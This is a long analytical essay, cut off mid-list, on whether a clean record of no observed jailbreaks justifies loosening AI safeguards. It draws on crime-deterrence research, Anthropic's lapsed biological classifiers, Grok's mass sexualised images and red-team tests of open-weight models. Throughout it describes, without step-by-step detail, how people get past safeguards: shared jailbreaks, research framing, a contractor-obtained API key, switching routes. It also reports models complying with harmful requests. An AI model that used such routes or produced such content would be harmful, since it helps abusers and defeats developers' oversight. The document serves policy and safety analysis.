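Displacement is the hardest of the three to estimate. Gonzalez-Navarro's final estimate for Mexico was that 18% of the prevented thefts moved to other states. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of them. The difference matters when considering whether to remove a guard. If most of the attackers it turned away are already causing harm elsewhere, removing it will bring some of them back, and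 the increase at the unguarded target will overstate the increase in total harm. If most of them had given up, nearly all of the increase will be new harm.

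## How do people who misuse AI differ from robbers?

A hijacker or a car thief has to turn up in person, and the police may catch them at the first attempt. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can fail a hundred times at home and come back the next day with a new account. Research on guards and thieves is therefore only a rough guide to AI. Some differences make an absence of observed jailbreaks stronger evidence than an absence of robberies, but more of them make it weaker.

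### Failure is cheap

A failed robbery at Fort Knox could end in prison or death, while someone whose jailbreak fails usually loses a few minutes, or at worst an account that is easy to replace. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied discussions of AI on underground cybercrime forums from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to July 2026. They found an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots and frequent requests for help getting around bans. Buyers do run some risk, since many recent offers of cheap access to Claude were scams.

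When a failed attempt has few consequences, more people try, so a lack of observed jailbreaks is due less to people staying away. It is therefore better evidence that the safeguards work than the lack of robberies at Fort Knox, because the safeguards have had to stop someone. Weakening them is also less dangerous in one respect, since fewer people are waiting for a better chance of success.

Punishment may still matter for serious crimes. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* suggests that the risk of losing an account or facing prosecution might deter some attackers, and some forum users know that the police could use chatbots to watch them. Effort also puts people off. A single attempt takes minutes, but getting through Anthropic's public challenge took days of work.

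### Some people attack for fun or for pay

Many people jailbreak chatbots as a hobby, whereas nobody tries to break into Fort Knox for fun. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 early jailbreakers in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. The interviewees included research scientists, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Curiosity and fun were major motives, and all 28 said they meant no harm.

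Ordinary users also try to get around chatbots' refusals. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 regular chatbot users in the UK. About 28% of those who answered the question had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Their reasons were split almost evenly among entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information.

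Hobbyists and paid testers keep attacking AI models even when criminals stay away, which makes an absence of observed jailbreaks more informative. But they are an imperfect substitute for criminals. Inie and colleagues recruited people who posted openly about their jailbreaks, so their sample would have missed anyone with a reason to hide. A hobbyist can succeed by getting one shocking paragraph to post as a screenshot, even if its chemistry is wrong, while someone making a weapon needs correct answers for weeks. Paid testers can work for longer, but Anthropic acknowledges that its bounty could become less effective if a universal jailbreak were worth more elsewhere.

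If a developer loosened a safeguard, hobbyists would probably be among the first to find the new gaps. Many would publish them, which would both warn the developer and help criminals.

### One success can serve everyone

A robber can take only as much gold as they can carry, but a person who finds a jailbreak can give it to thousands of others and still have it. Inie and colleagues describe jailbreaking as a team effort, in which people borrowed and modified each other's prompts and a few prolific users kept public collections. Criminals share tools too, and Hughes and colleagues cite 2023 research on 212 services offering jailbroken AI, all of which relied on eight underlying systems.

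Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of finding a jailbreak. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, the expected number of people with a jailbreak is one. If they share, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a jailbreak and all 1,000 can use it, so the expected number is about 630. The chance of a clean record, with no jailbreaks found, is 37% in both cases. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of low risk when people share, because it is equally likely whether the danger is isolated or widespread misuse.

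Sharing also makes it more dangerous to weaken safeguards. If weaker safeguards raised each person's chance of finding a jailbreak to 1%, at least one person in a group of 1,000 would almost certainly find one, and the other 999 could use it without any skill.

The developer can limit the damage by fixing jailbreaks quickly once they spread. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, users had early successes but became frustrated after late 2024. Working jailbreaks became hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. That may be long enough for a fraudster but is too short for most projects that take months.

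### Attackers can switch to another model

People who give up on misusing one AI model can try dozens of others, whereas a robber who gives up on Fort Knox will struggle to find a similar pile of gold without guards. Forum users told each other that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter safeguards than the American ones. They also turned to open-weight models that they could run on their own computers, where an old jailbreak keeps working because no developer can update the copy. These models were slower, though, and generally much less useful.

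A model's clean record is therefore weaker evidence that few people want to misuse AI, because those who do may be using a different model. The danger of loosening the model's safeguards depends on how it compares with the alternatives. If an open-weight model is equally useful for misuse, loosening the safeguards mostly changes where the misuse happens. If the guarded model is far better, attackers will have a reason to return to it, and many probably will, since forum users were still looking for ways to jailbreak the mainstream models in 2026.

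Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is less common than people expect. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 studies of situational crime prevention, which means making crimes harder to commit with measures such as better locks. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations, and in 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefit", in which crime also fell beyond the intended target. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a review of policing focused on particular areas, likewise concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable".

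These are percentages of observations, not offenders, so they don't mean that 26% of thieves moved elsewhere. The reasons for the pattern may not apply to AI either. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) predicts that many offenders will give up when they lose an easy target, partly because much crime depends on particular places, such as an industrial area that is deserted after closing time. A burglar may not know another place like it, whereas opening a different chatbot takes a minute. Displacement is therefore probably more common among people who misuse AI, although some of them will also give up.

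### A success may leave no trace

If someone stole gold from Fort Knox, an audit would show that it was missing. A jailbreak doesn't remove anything, so the developer may never learn of it.

Much misuse doesn't require a jailbreak, so a developer can have many criminal customers without any known jailbreaks. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can look like any other urgent message from work. The harmful part is the page or file, which isn't shown to the model, so the only way to make the model refuse all such requests would be to stop it writing emails. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues found that forum members adopted Claude on a large scale from January 2026, overwhelmingly for routine programming in illegal businesses rather than for hacking itself.

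A clean record is less informative when successful misuse can go unnoticed. Loosening the safeguards is also more dangerous, because the harm may continue for a long time before the developer realises it should tighten them again. The phishing email is a partial exception. Loosening changes little there, because the model will write the email even under the strong safeguards.

### Attackers adapt within hours

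Hijackers took about three years to lose interest in Cuba as a destination. Inie and colleagues report that people were publishing ways to make the large technology companies' first chatbots misbehave within hours of their release. Attackers can now automate part of the search for these methods, as AISI did when it attacked Anthropic's classifiers.

A clean record therefore goes out of date quickly, and attackers may exploit a weakened safeguard almost at once. But a developer that loosens its rules on ordinary cybercrime might also see the results within days and reverse the change with a software update, which is much easier than rehiring the garrison at Fort Knox. A quick reversal does little good with biological weapons, because the first clear sign of trouble could come months after someone got help from the model.

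### The prize grows

An AI model becomes more attractive to attackers as it becomes more capable, even if its safeguards stay the same. Anthropic measured this by giving people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Members of a control group, who had only the internet, scored an average of 25%. The other participants also had a Claude model without safeguards:

| Model | Score relative to the control group |
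|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 times as high |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 times as high |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times as high |

Even with Opus 4, every participant made critical errors, and a good written plan is still far from a working weapon. But the trend matters for anyone who decides whether to attack by weighing the likely gain against the effort and risk. Among such people, doubling the value of success attracts as many new attackers as doubling the chance of success.

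A clean record for an older model is therefore weak evidence about a newer one, and loosening safeguards becomes more dangerous as models improve. Hughes and colleagues found little sign on the forums that AI had helped beginners become hackers, but a more capable model could change that, and many people who had ignored jailbreaks might then want one.

### Many people simply ask

The economic model of crime assumes that people weigh the odds. Many people who want to misuse AI probably just type a request and do something else if the model refuses.

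The UK survey suggests that many others persist. Of the 338 people who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up question, 231 had tried at least once to get the output anyway. Some of these attempts were innocent. One person wanted a gory scene for a book they were writing. The survey also counted people, not refusals, so someone who accepted nine refusals and argued with the tenth would count as having tried.

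A developer may also find it hard to tell who has given up. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict et al., 2026) examined public logs of people asking ChatGPT for stories and matched each edited prompt with the earlier version it most resembled. In 94% of cases, the earlier version came from a different conversation. That figure covers all edits, not just those made after a refusal, but it shows that someone who seems to stop after a refusal may have reworded the request in a new chat.

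Evidence from outside AI suggests that many people do stop after a warning. From 2021, Pornhub showed a warning to UK users whose searches suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material, and it added a chatbot the following year. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) found that most sessions that triggered the warning did not appear to include another such search. They counted sessions instead of people and had no figures from before the warnings began. Data from one site also can't show whether people searched elsewhere.

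Weaker safeguards would immediately help people who just ask for harmful assistance, without anyone having to discover a weakness or change their behaviour. In this respect, loosening safeguards is more dangerous than removing guards, because a thief might not notice that the guards had gone. The effect is also easier to forecast, because the developer can check how many of the requests it has already refused would get through a looser filter. A clean record alone doesn't contain this information, since it counts only successful misuse.

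### How the differences add up

| Difference from robbery | Clean record as evidence | Loosening safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is cheap | Stronger, because more people try | Less dangerous, because fewer people are waiting for better odds |
| Some attack for fun or pay | Stronger, but mainly for the kinds of attack they attempt | Mixed, because published gaps help both sides |
| Jailbreaks are easy to copy | Weaker | More dangerous |
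| Attackers can switch models | Weaker | Depends on how much better the guarded model is |
| Success may be invisible | Weaker | More dangerous |
| Attackers adapt quickly | Weaker, because it dates quickly | More dangerous, though easier to reverse |
| The prize grows | Weaker for newer models | More dangerous |
| Many people simply ask | Weaker, unless the developer also counts refusals | More dangerous at once, but easier to forecast |

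The importance of each difference varies with the attacker.

**The curious user** wants amusement or an answer and has little to lose. Curious users probably make a large share of failed attempts, so an absence of observed jailbreaks is quite good evidence that the safeguards withstand casual attacks. If a developer loosened the safeguards, these users would immediately get more of what they asked for, but most would do nothing harmful with it. The main danger is that they would publish a jailbreak that others could use.

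**The petty criminal** wants money for little effort. Hughes and colleagues found much excitement on the forums about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as jailbroken and built for crime, but hardly any evidence that they were useful. People who claimed to have developed one admitted it was no better than a jailbroken ChatGPT. Beginners preferred ready-made hacking scripts, and experienced programmers mostly needed ordinary coding help, which doesn't require a jailbreak.

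Safeguards seem to work fairly well against petty criminals because they add cost and inconvenience to businesses with thin profits. In 2023, one forum user was selling fake nude images of real women for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues see the market for such images as a sign that safeguards were stopping untrained people from making their own, and suggest that researchers could use the prices to track how well safeguards work. If safeguards became weaker, petty criminals who had switched to inferior models would probably return quickly, and some of the damage would be more fraud and harassment.

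This evidence comes from forums that anyone can join. Successful criminals may keep quiet or talk in private groups, although Hughes and colleagues would have expected people to sell working methods on the forums if many had them. They also warn that safeguards "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

Blocking matters most for **the lone would-be mass killer with little training**. Anthropic expects such a person to need help for weeks or months, in which case a three-day jailbreak or a weaker model that makes more mistakes would be of limited use. Anthropic is not certain, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

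Such people are also so rare that a clean record contains almost no information about them. If one of them made a serious attempt once every ten years, about 90% of years would be clean even if the safeguards stopped nobody. Someone who expects to die in the attack may not care much about prison, but the fear of being discovered beforehand could still deter them. Some may ask an AI for help directly and give up when it refuses. Weaker safeguards would help these people without any jailbreak.

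A state-backed group has experts, money and time, and a ban is only a minor nuisance to it. It has strong reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, so the absence of observed jailbreaks is very weak evidence that it has failed to find one. The group can also run open-weight models on its own computers.

Anthropic separately assesses the risk that expert teams with moderate resources might develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. In February 2026 it judged this risk low because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give well-resourced groups real help with such weapons. It had not extended its classifiers to all the relevant uses, partly because doing so could hold back beneficial research. The low risk therefore depended mainly on the model's limitations, which later models may not share. Loosening a filter designed to stop beginners would probably help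 a state-backed group less than it would help a beginner, since the group already has much of the knowledge, but it could still save the group's experts a lot of time.

### What survives of the Fort Knox argument

The earlier example of 1,000 potential attackers assumed that each attempt cost 1 and that 980 of them valued success at between 0 and 100. Suppose an attempt costs only 0.01, which is closer to the cost of typing prompts into a chatbot. As before, 0.1% of attempts succeed against strong safeguards and 10% against weak ones.

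| Cost of an attempt | Attempts, strong safeguards | Attempts, weak safeguards | Successes, strong safeguards | Successes, weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 902 | 0.02 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 902 | 999 | 0.9 | 100 |

When an attempt costs 1, nearly all the additional successes under weaker safeguards come from people who had stayed away. When it costs 0.01, most of the 1,000 people are already trying, and weakening the safeguards brings in only 97 more. A developer that counted the 902 existing attempts and assumed the number wouldn't change would forecast 90 successes, which is close to the true figure. The Fort Knox argument's point about unseen, deterred attackers therefore matters much less at the lower cost.

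A clean record is still a poor reason to weaken the safeguards. With strong safeguards, the chance of a period with no successful attempts is about 41%, but weakening them would multiply the expected number of successes by about 110. Almost all of that increase would come from blocking fewer attempts, since the number of people who try would hardly change.

Deterrence still matters when an attempt takes a lot of effort or is risky. Finding a universal jailbreak can take a week of work, and buying one from a criminal risks exposure. A beginner trying to make a biological weapon may need one, so the original argument about deterrence applies best to some of the most dangerous misuse.

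## What has happened where AI safeguards were missing?

We can learn how people behave under weak safeguards from cases where AI models have already run without much protection. Anthropic mistakenly left its biological classifiers off for a large group of contractors. The chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real women for people who simply asked. Open-weight models are available to anyone who wants to remove their safeguards. The results range from no known misuse to millions of images in under two weeks.

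### Eleven months without classifiers

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the results in training. Anthropic launched its biological classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on any traffic from the platforms used for this work until April 2026. It disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

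The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached the company's usual review. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that would have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, and a red-teaming role would have been enough to get this access.

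After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything people had typed on the platforms in that period and flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

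The review is weakest for red-teaming, where an attacker was most likely to be. Red-teamers are allowed to ask about weapons all day, so the job would have suited someone with bad intentions. Staff read only about 8% of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If one had come from an attacker, the sample would probably not have included it, and a reader might not have been able to tell it from the honest ones.

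### What the contractors' behaviour can show

Even if none of the 50,000 misused the models, that would be weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic announced that it was switching off its biological classifiers.

Very few people can have known about the gap. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms when it wrote its February risk report, so an outsider had no particular reason to seek a job with a vendor. A contractor could have discovered the gap by asking a question the classifiers would normally block, but most had no reason to ask one. An announcement of such a gap would reach everybody, including people who had not tried because they expected to fail.

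Anthropic was paying for the contractors' conversations, and their employer knew who they were, so they probably also assumed that someone was reading. Much of the deterrent effect of being watched would therefore have remained, even though the classifiers were no longer blocking requests. Refusal training is a separate layer, so the models may still have refused many of the requests that the classifiers would have caught.

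The contractors were also people who had applied for paid work rating chatbot answers, not a sample of attackers. If one person in a million would seriously try to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help, a random group of 50,000 would have a 95% chance of containing no such person, while a public service with 100 million users would have about 100.

In a smaller incident on the same platforms, a few contractors knowingly exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using the models directly. An outside tip led Anthropic to them in April 2026. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which they could reach without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

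The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it unlikely that these contractors were working on biological weapons and worried more that they might have been copying the model's abilities into another model. Even so, a few people in a group with no special interest in misuse had made some effort to get access to a stronger model, and Anthropic found out only through a tip.

The larger gap is better evidence about the clean record itself. Anthropic changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of what it had missed. (The same August report separately raised the company's rating for harm from misaligned models.) The company also said the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is reasonable, because a mistake that lasts eleven months and affects 133 million exchanges is much more likely at a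 company with several such mistakes than at one with almost none.

These gaps would not appear in a count of jailbreaks, because users don't need a jailbreak when the classifier isn't running. thezvi comments that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used the model where the classifiers weren't running.

### The flood of images from Grok

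In the summer of 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* reports that a flood of sexualised images came months later, after an update to the image feature at the end of December. People on the social network X could ask Grok to depict a real woman in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly.

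To estimate the scale, the New York Times (2026) made a deliberately conservative count of images of women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used a broader definition.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days |
| Images Grok posted | Over 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Sexualised images | At least 1.8 million (41%), women only | About 3 million (65%), men, women and children |

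The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH based its estimate on a sample of 20,000 images, of which an AI tool classed 12,995 as sexualised. If the sample was random, the sampling error is under one percentage point, so possible errors in the tool's classification are the larger source of doubt. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures that Grok made from text alone. The estimate includes about 23,000 images of children, a figure that must have been extrapolated from only about 100 images in the sample.

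Three million images in 11 days is about 11,000 an hour, and even the lower count is more than 8,000.

xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. The number of explicit deepfakes there fell noticeably. But the standalone Grok app still made pictures for people who paid nothing, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted the same day. Lawmakers and victims called the paywall "insulting" and "not effective", according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*. On 14 January X announced a second set of restrictions, this time to stop Grok undressing images of real people (Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, links the move to a global backlash).

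Neither step ended the problem. On 19 January AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 2,000 user conversations and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) also reports that people could avoid the restrictions on X by going to Grok's own website or to Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. Nine Reuters reporters then ran dozens of test prompts and found that Grok still produced such images, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). These tests show that misuse remained possible, but they don't give an hourly rate to compare with the one before the restrictions, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions reduced it.

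### Why this kind of misuse responds so fast

Users didn't need a jailbreak to make one of these images. They typed a sentence, waited a few seconds and saw whether it had worked. Grok posted the results publicly, so each success also showed other people the method. A great many people evidently wanted such pictures, at least when they were free. When xAI required payment or blocked one route, some people presumably gave up, but others only had to open another page.

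The spicy mode had existed for months before the surge in misuse, so weak safeguards alone may not have been enough to cause it. The December update seems to have triggered the surge. A developer with weak safeguards can therefore see little misuse for a while, then a sharp rise when a new feature makes misuse easier.

Biological weapons have almost none of these characteristics. The work takes months, few people want to do it, and someone who gets a bad answer may not realise until an experiment fails. The speed of the response to Grok therefore doesn't show how soon a developer would notice a change in this kind of misuse. At 11,000 images an hour, anyone counting would notice the same day if the rate halved. If serious attempts at a biological weapon doubled from one every ten years to one every five, the share of years with no attempt would fall only from about 90% to 82%, and the difference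 would take decades to see.

If a developer loosened its biology filter and watched for two weeks because Grok's problem had appeared that quickly, it would learn about curious users but very little about would-be killers. The three million sexualised images in Grok's case are also no evidence that large numbers of people want to commit mass murder.

### The case from open-weight models

Sceptics of the Fort Knox argument can make a better case by pointing to models without safeguards. Versions of capable open-weight models with their safeguards removed are already publicly available on the same sites as the originals, and no known catastrophe has followed. If many would-be attackers were only waiting for an unguarded model, they should have acted by now. Perhaps hardly anyone wants to attack, in which case the strong filters on closed models mostly get in the way of biologists.

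This is the right kind of evidence because it avoids much of the Lucas critique. It shows how people behave when weak safeguards are public knowledge, which they were not in the contractor gap.

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, make a similar argument about terrorism. They point out that a country has a practically unlimited number of unguarded targets, such as shopping centres, restaurants and railway lines. Someone with a rifle or a car could attack one however tight airport security is. Yet such attacks were rare in the United States in the decade after September 2001. Mueller and Stewart infer that the country had few capable terrorists to begin with, so security deserves only limited credit for the rarity of attacks.

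John Mueller and Mark Stewart's *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) calculates that, to justify its cost, the extra American spending on domestic security since 2001 would have to stop more than four attacks a day of the kind that failed in Times Square in 2010, all of which would otherwise have succeeded. But their work on airline security found that strengthened cockpit doors were good value and air marshals were poor value.

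Displacement strengthens their argument. If airport security pushes terrorists towards softer targets, those targets should see more attacks than they otherwise would, so a lack of attacks there is even stronger evidence. The same applies to attackers who give up on a closed AI model.

### How unguarded the open models are

The sceptics are right that many models offer little resistance. In July 2026 counter-terrorism specialists published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single question, with no jailbreak or second try. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. When the specialists made the same requests but presented the purpose as research instead of harm, the models complied with 42% of them, up from 17%.

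Protection also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests involving explosives, but helped with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. Two of the 27 models had had their safeguards deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. An open-weight model from Abu Dhabi was among the safest in the test, so developers can release such models with decent safeguards, but users can remove those safeguards.

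Tests of recent Chinese models gave similar results. FAR.AI reported on its *News* page in May 2026 that attackers with little skill could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain it tested. A published jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. In September FAR.AI tested Qoder, a Chinese coding tool, and got it to help with 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests.

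It is less clear that nothing has followed. The specialists behind the July test also keep a list of more than 30 real plots and attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. These cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The list covers AI tools in general, not just open-weight models, and some or all of the attacks might have happened without AI. Still, it means the open-weight argument has to rest on the absence of a catastrophe, not the absence of violent misuse.

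### The capability gap

A terrorist who wants to kill at random loses little by choosing a shopping centre without guards, because it is as full of people as one with guards, but an attacker who settles for an open-weight model may give up a lot of capability.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a 32-step cyberattack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, so its weaker result seems to reflect a lack of ability, and removing the safeguards would probably not have closed the gap.

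Many harmful projects are useless until the last step works. An attacker who gets halfway into a hospital's network has not stolen half its records. A moderate gap in ability can thus make a large difference to the chance of success, and this weakens what an absence of catastrophes can show about people's intentions. Two invented cases illustrate the problem:

| | Few people want to try | Many people want to try |
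|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of success with the best open-weight model | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of success with a stronger model, unguarded | 20% | 20% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.2 | 2 |

With the open-weight model, about 98% of years pass without a success in both cases, so an observer who sees only successes can't tell the two cases apart. If a developer removed the safeguards from the stronger model, there would be one success every five years in the first case and two every year in the second. The table also assumes that no new people would try because the odds were better.

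The sceptics' argument gets stronger as open-weight models catch up with guarded ones. If an open-weight model were just as capable as the guarded one, the chances of success would be the same with both, and years without incident with the first would be a fair guide to the second. This may already be true for tasks that open-weight models do well, such as writing a phishing email.

Some attackers evidently think Claude's advantage over open-weight models is worth some trouble. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users in Anthropic's five biological cases had "circumvented controls" on access, though they could have used an open-weight model without hiding from anybody. They may have wanted Claude for its ability or merely for convenience, and they may also have used open-weight models unobserved.

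The gap also affects how much warning there would be. thezvi is not very worried by a model that makes a weapons project 1.42 times as productive (a figure from a study of 2025 models), but is much more worried by one that lets people do things they otherwise could not. If the second kind of help matters most, people could use weaker models for years without serious incidents until a model becomes capable enough to provide it.

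### Too little time and too few attempts

Unguarded models have been available for years, but not ones as capable as K3. Moonshot published K3's parameters on 27 July 2026, so by early December they had been public for just over four months. Someone who began a biological weapons project when K3 came out might well still be working on it.

K3's size further shortens its effective exposure to attackers. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it is far too large for a home computer, so an attacker would need access to powerful hardware or a company willing to host a version without safeguards. When Moonshot released the model, nobody outside the company could say how easy it would be to remove those safeguards. Mueller and Stewart, by contrast, could draw on a decade in which every shopping centre was open to anyone with a car.

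Catastrophic attacks would be rare even if the danger were real. Anthropic's August report estimates the risk that a well-resourced group develops and uses a new biological weapon far worse than Covid-19. According to thezvi, the estimate multiplies three probabilities: 1–10% that a given group tries, 1–10% that an attempt succeeds, and 5–20% per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Anthropic treats an overall risk of 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, as a high estimate. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, citing past accidents and the number of states that might try.

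A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence about the level of risk. If the risk were 0.2% a year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 99.4%. If it were 2% a year, the chance would still be 94%. An observer who initially thought these two risk levels equally likely would, after three years without a catastrophe, give the higher one a probability of just under 49%.

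thezvi suspects that harm will lag well behind ability. Very few people want to carry out such an attack, the practical barriers are high, and most people who could do something drastic never get round to it. So an attack may come only long after AI has made one possible. This supports the sceptics' belief that few people would try, but it also means that quiet in the first months after a release is what anyone should expect, whether or not the release was dangerous.

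Terrorist groups can be slow to adopt new technology too. Sceptics of AI terrorism argue that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that many predicted threats remain hypothetical. The specialists who ran the July test accept most of this but draw the opposite conclusion, because they think an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer meets those criteria very well, and nobody can cut off access to it.

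### Misuse that nobody is in a position to see

A closed model's developer can investigate suspicious accounts, which is how Anthropic found its biological cases. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no account to ban, and the developer gets no logs, so it doesn't see failed attempts. Those attempts are the best clue to how many people are interested. The absence of reported attempts therefore means much less for K3 than for Claude.

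Court cases reveal some misuse, but only months or years later, and only when prosecutors bring charges. Even an attack can go unnoticed if it fails. In 1993 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities learned what had happened only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the city's subway in 1995. If people are now making similar failed attempts with help from open-weight models, it might take just as long to find out.

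Some of the harm would also be hard to recognise as AI misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI that lets criminals work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack is a greater danger in cybercrime than AI that produces exploits in bulk. This could lead to a general rise in theft and extortion, and investigators who found that data had been stolen would often not see that a model had helped.

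This difficulty is smaller for Mueller and Stewart's argument, because a bomb in a shopping centre is front-page news the same day, and even failed plots often end in an arrest.

### Whether one guarded model matters when others are unguarded

A related argument applies regardless of how many people want to misuse AI. If an attacker can use an unguarded model instead, the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT only change which model the attacker uses, so a developer that removed them would add little to the total harm.

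FAR.AI launched its comparison of four leading models under the slogan that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model". According to its *News* page, it proposed a minimum standard for all developers, built entirely from defences that at least some of them already use. If attackers go to the least protected model, the remedy is to strengthen that model's safeguards.

The slogan fits harms that almost any model can help with. For harder tasks, an attacker wants the most useful model they can get, which may not be the least guarded. On the cyberattack test, a criminal with only K3 could expect to get to about step 17. If a developer removed the safeguards from one of the strongest American models, the same criminal could get to about step 28. Removing them from a model that reaches step 15 would make almost no difference. The value of a model's safeguards therefore depends on how much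 more capable it is than the best unguarded alternative.

If open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by eight months, safeguards on a new model keep its abilities from most attackers for about eight months. That delay can be worthwhile because software companies can use it to fix the flaws that the new model can find. But the case for an old model's safeguards gets weaker as open models catch up, even if the model's own record never changes.

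Anthropic's August report considers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add to that from other companies' models, which thezvi welcomes. The added risk is the relevant measure for a developer deciding alone whether to loosen a safeguard, but it can mislead an industry. Suppose five companies have equally capable, well-guarded models. The first to drop its safeguards gives attackers something new. Each of the other four can then correctly say that following would add little risk. Once all five have dropped their safeguards, none can reduce the risk much by restoring its own alone.

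A developer that weakens or removes the safeguards on a closed model can restore them later, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The Grok episode is some of the best evidence against the claim that one more unguarded model adds little harm. Tools that could undress a woman in a photograph already existed, and people were selling such images on criminal forums in 2023. Grok then made it free and easy to create them on a major social network, and produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Some of those users might otherwise have gone elsewhere, but most very probably would not have. For misuse that takes little skill, a new unguarded tool can add a great deal of harm just by being more convenient than the old ones.

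## What evidence could support weakening a safeguard?

Cases like Anthropic's contractor gap and the flood of images from Grok show what people do under weak safeguards, but only after the fact. Before loosening a safeguard, a developer needs to know how hard the weaker version would be to bypass, how much someone could do after bypassing it, and how many more people would try. It can test the first two directly, but the third is much harder to measure, especially for the worst kinds of misuse.

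### A safety case for safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has to show that the expected harm is below a set threshold, which need not be zero. It does this in four steps:

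1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Paid testers try to get answers past the safeguards. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's) and plots each tester's progress against the hours they have spent.
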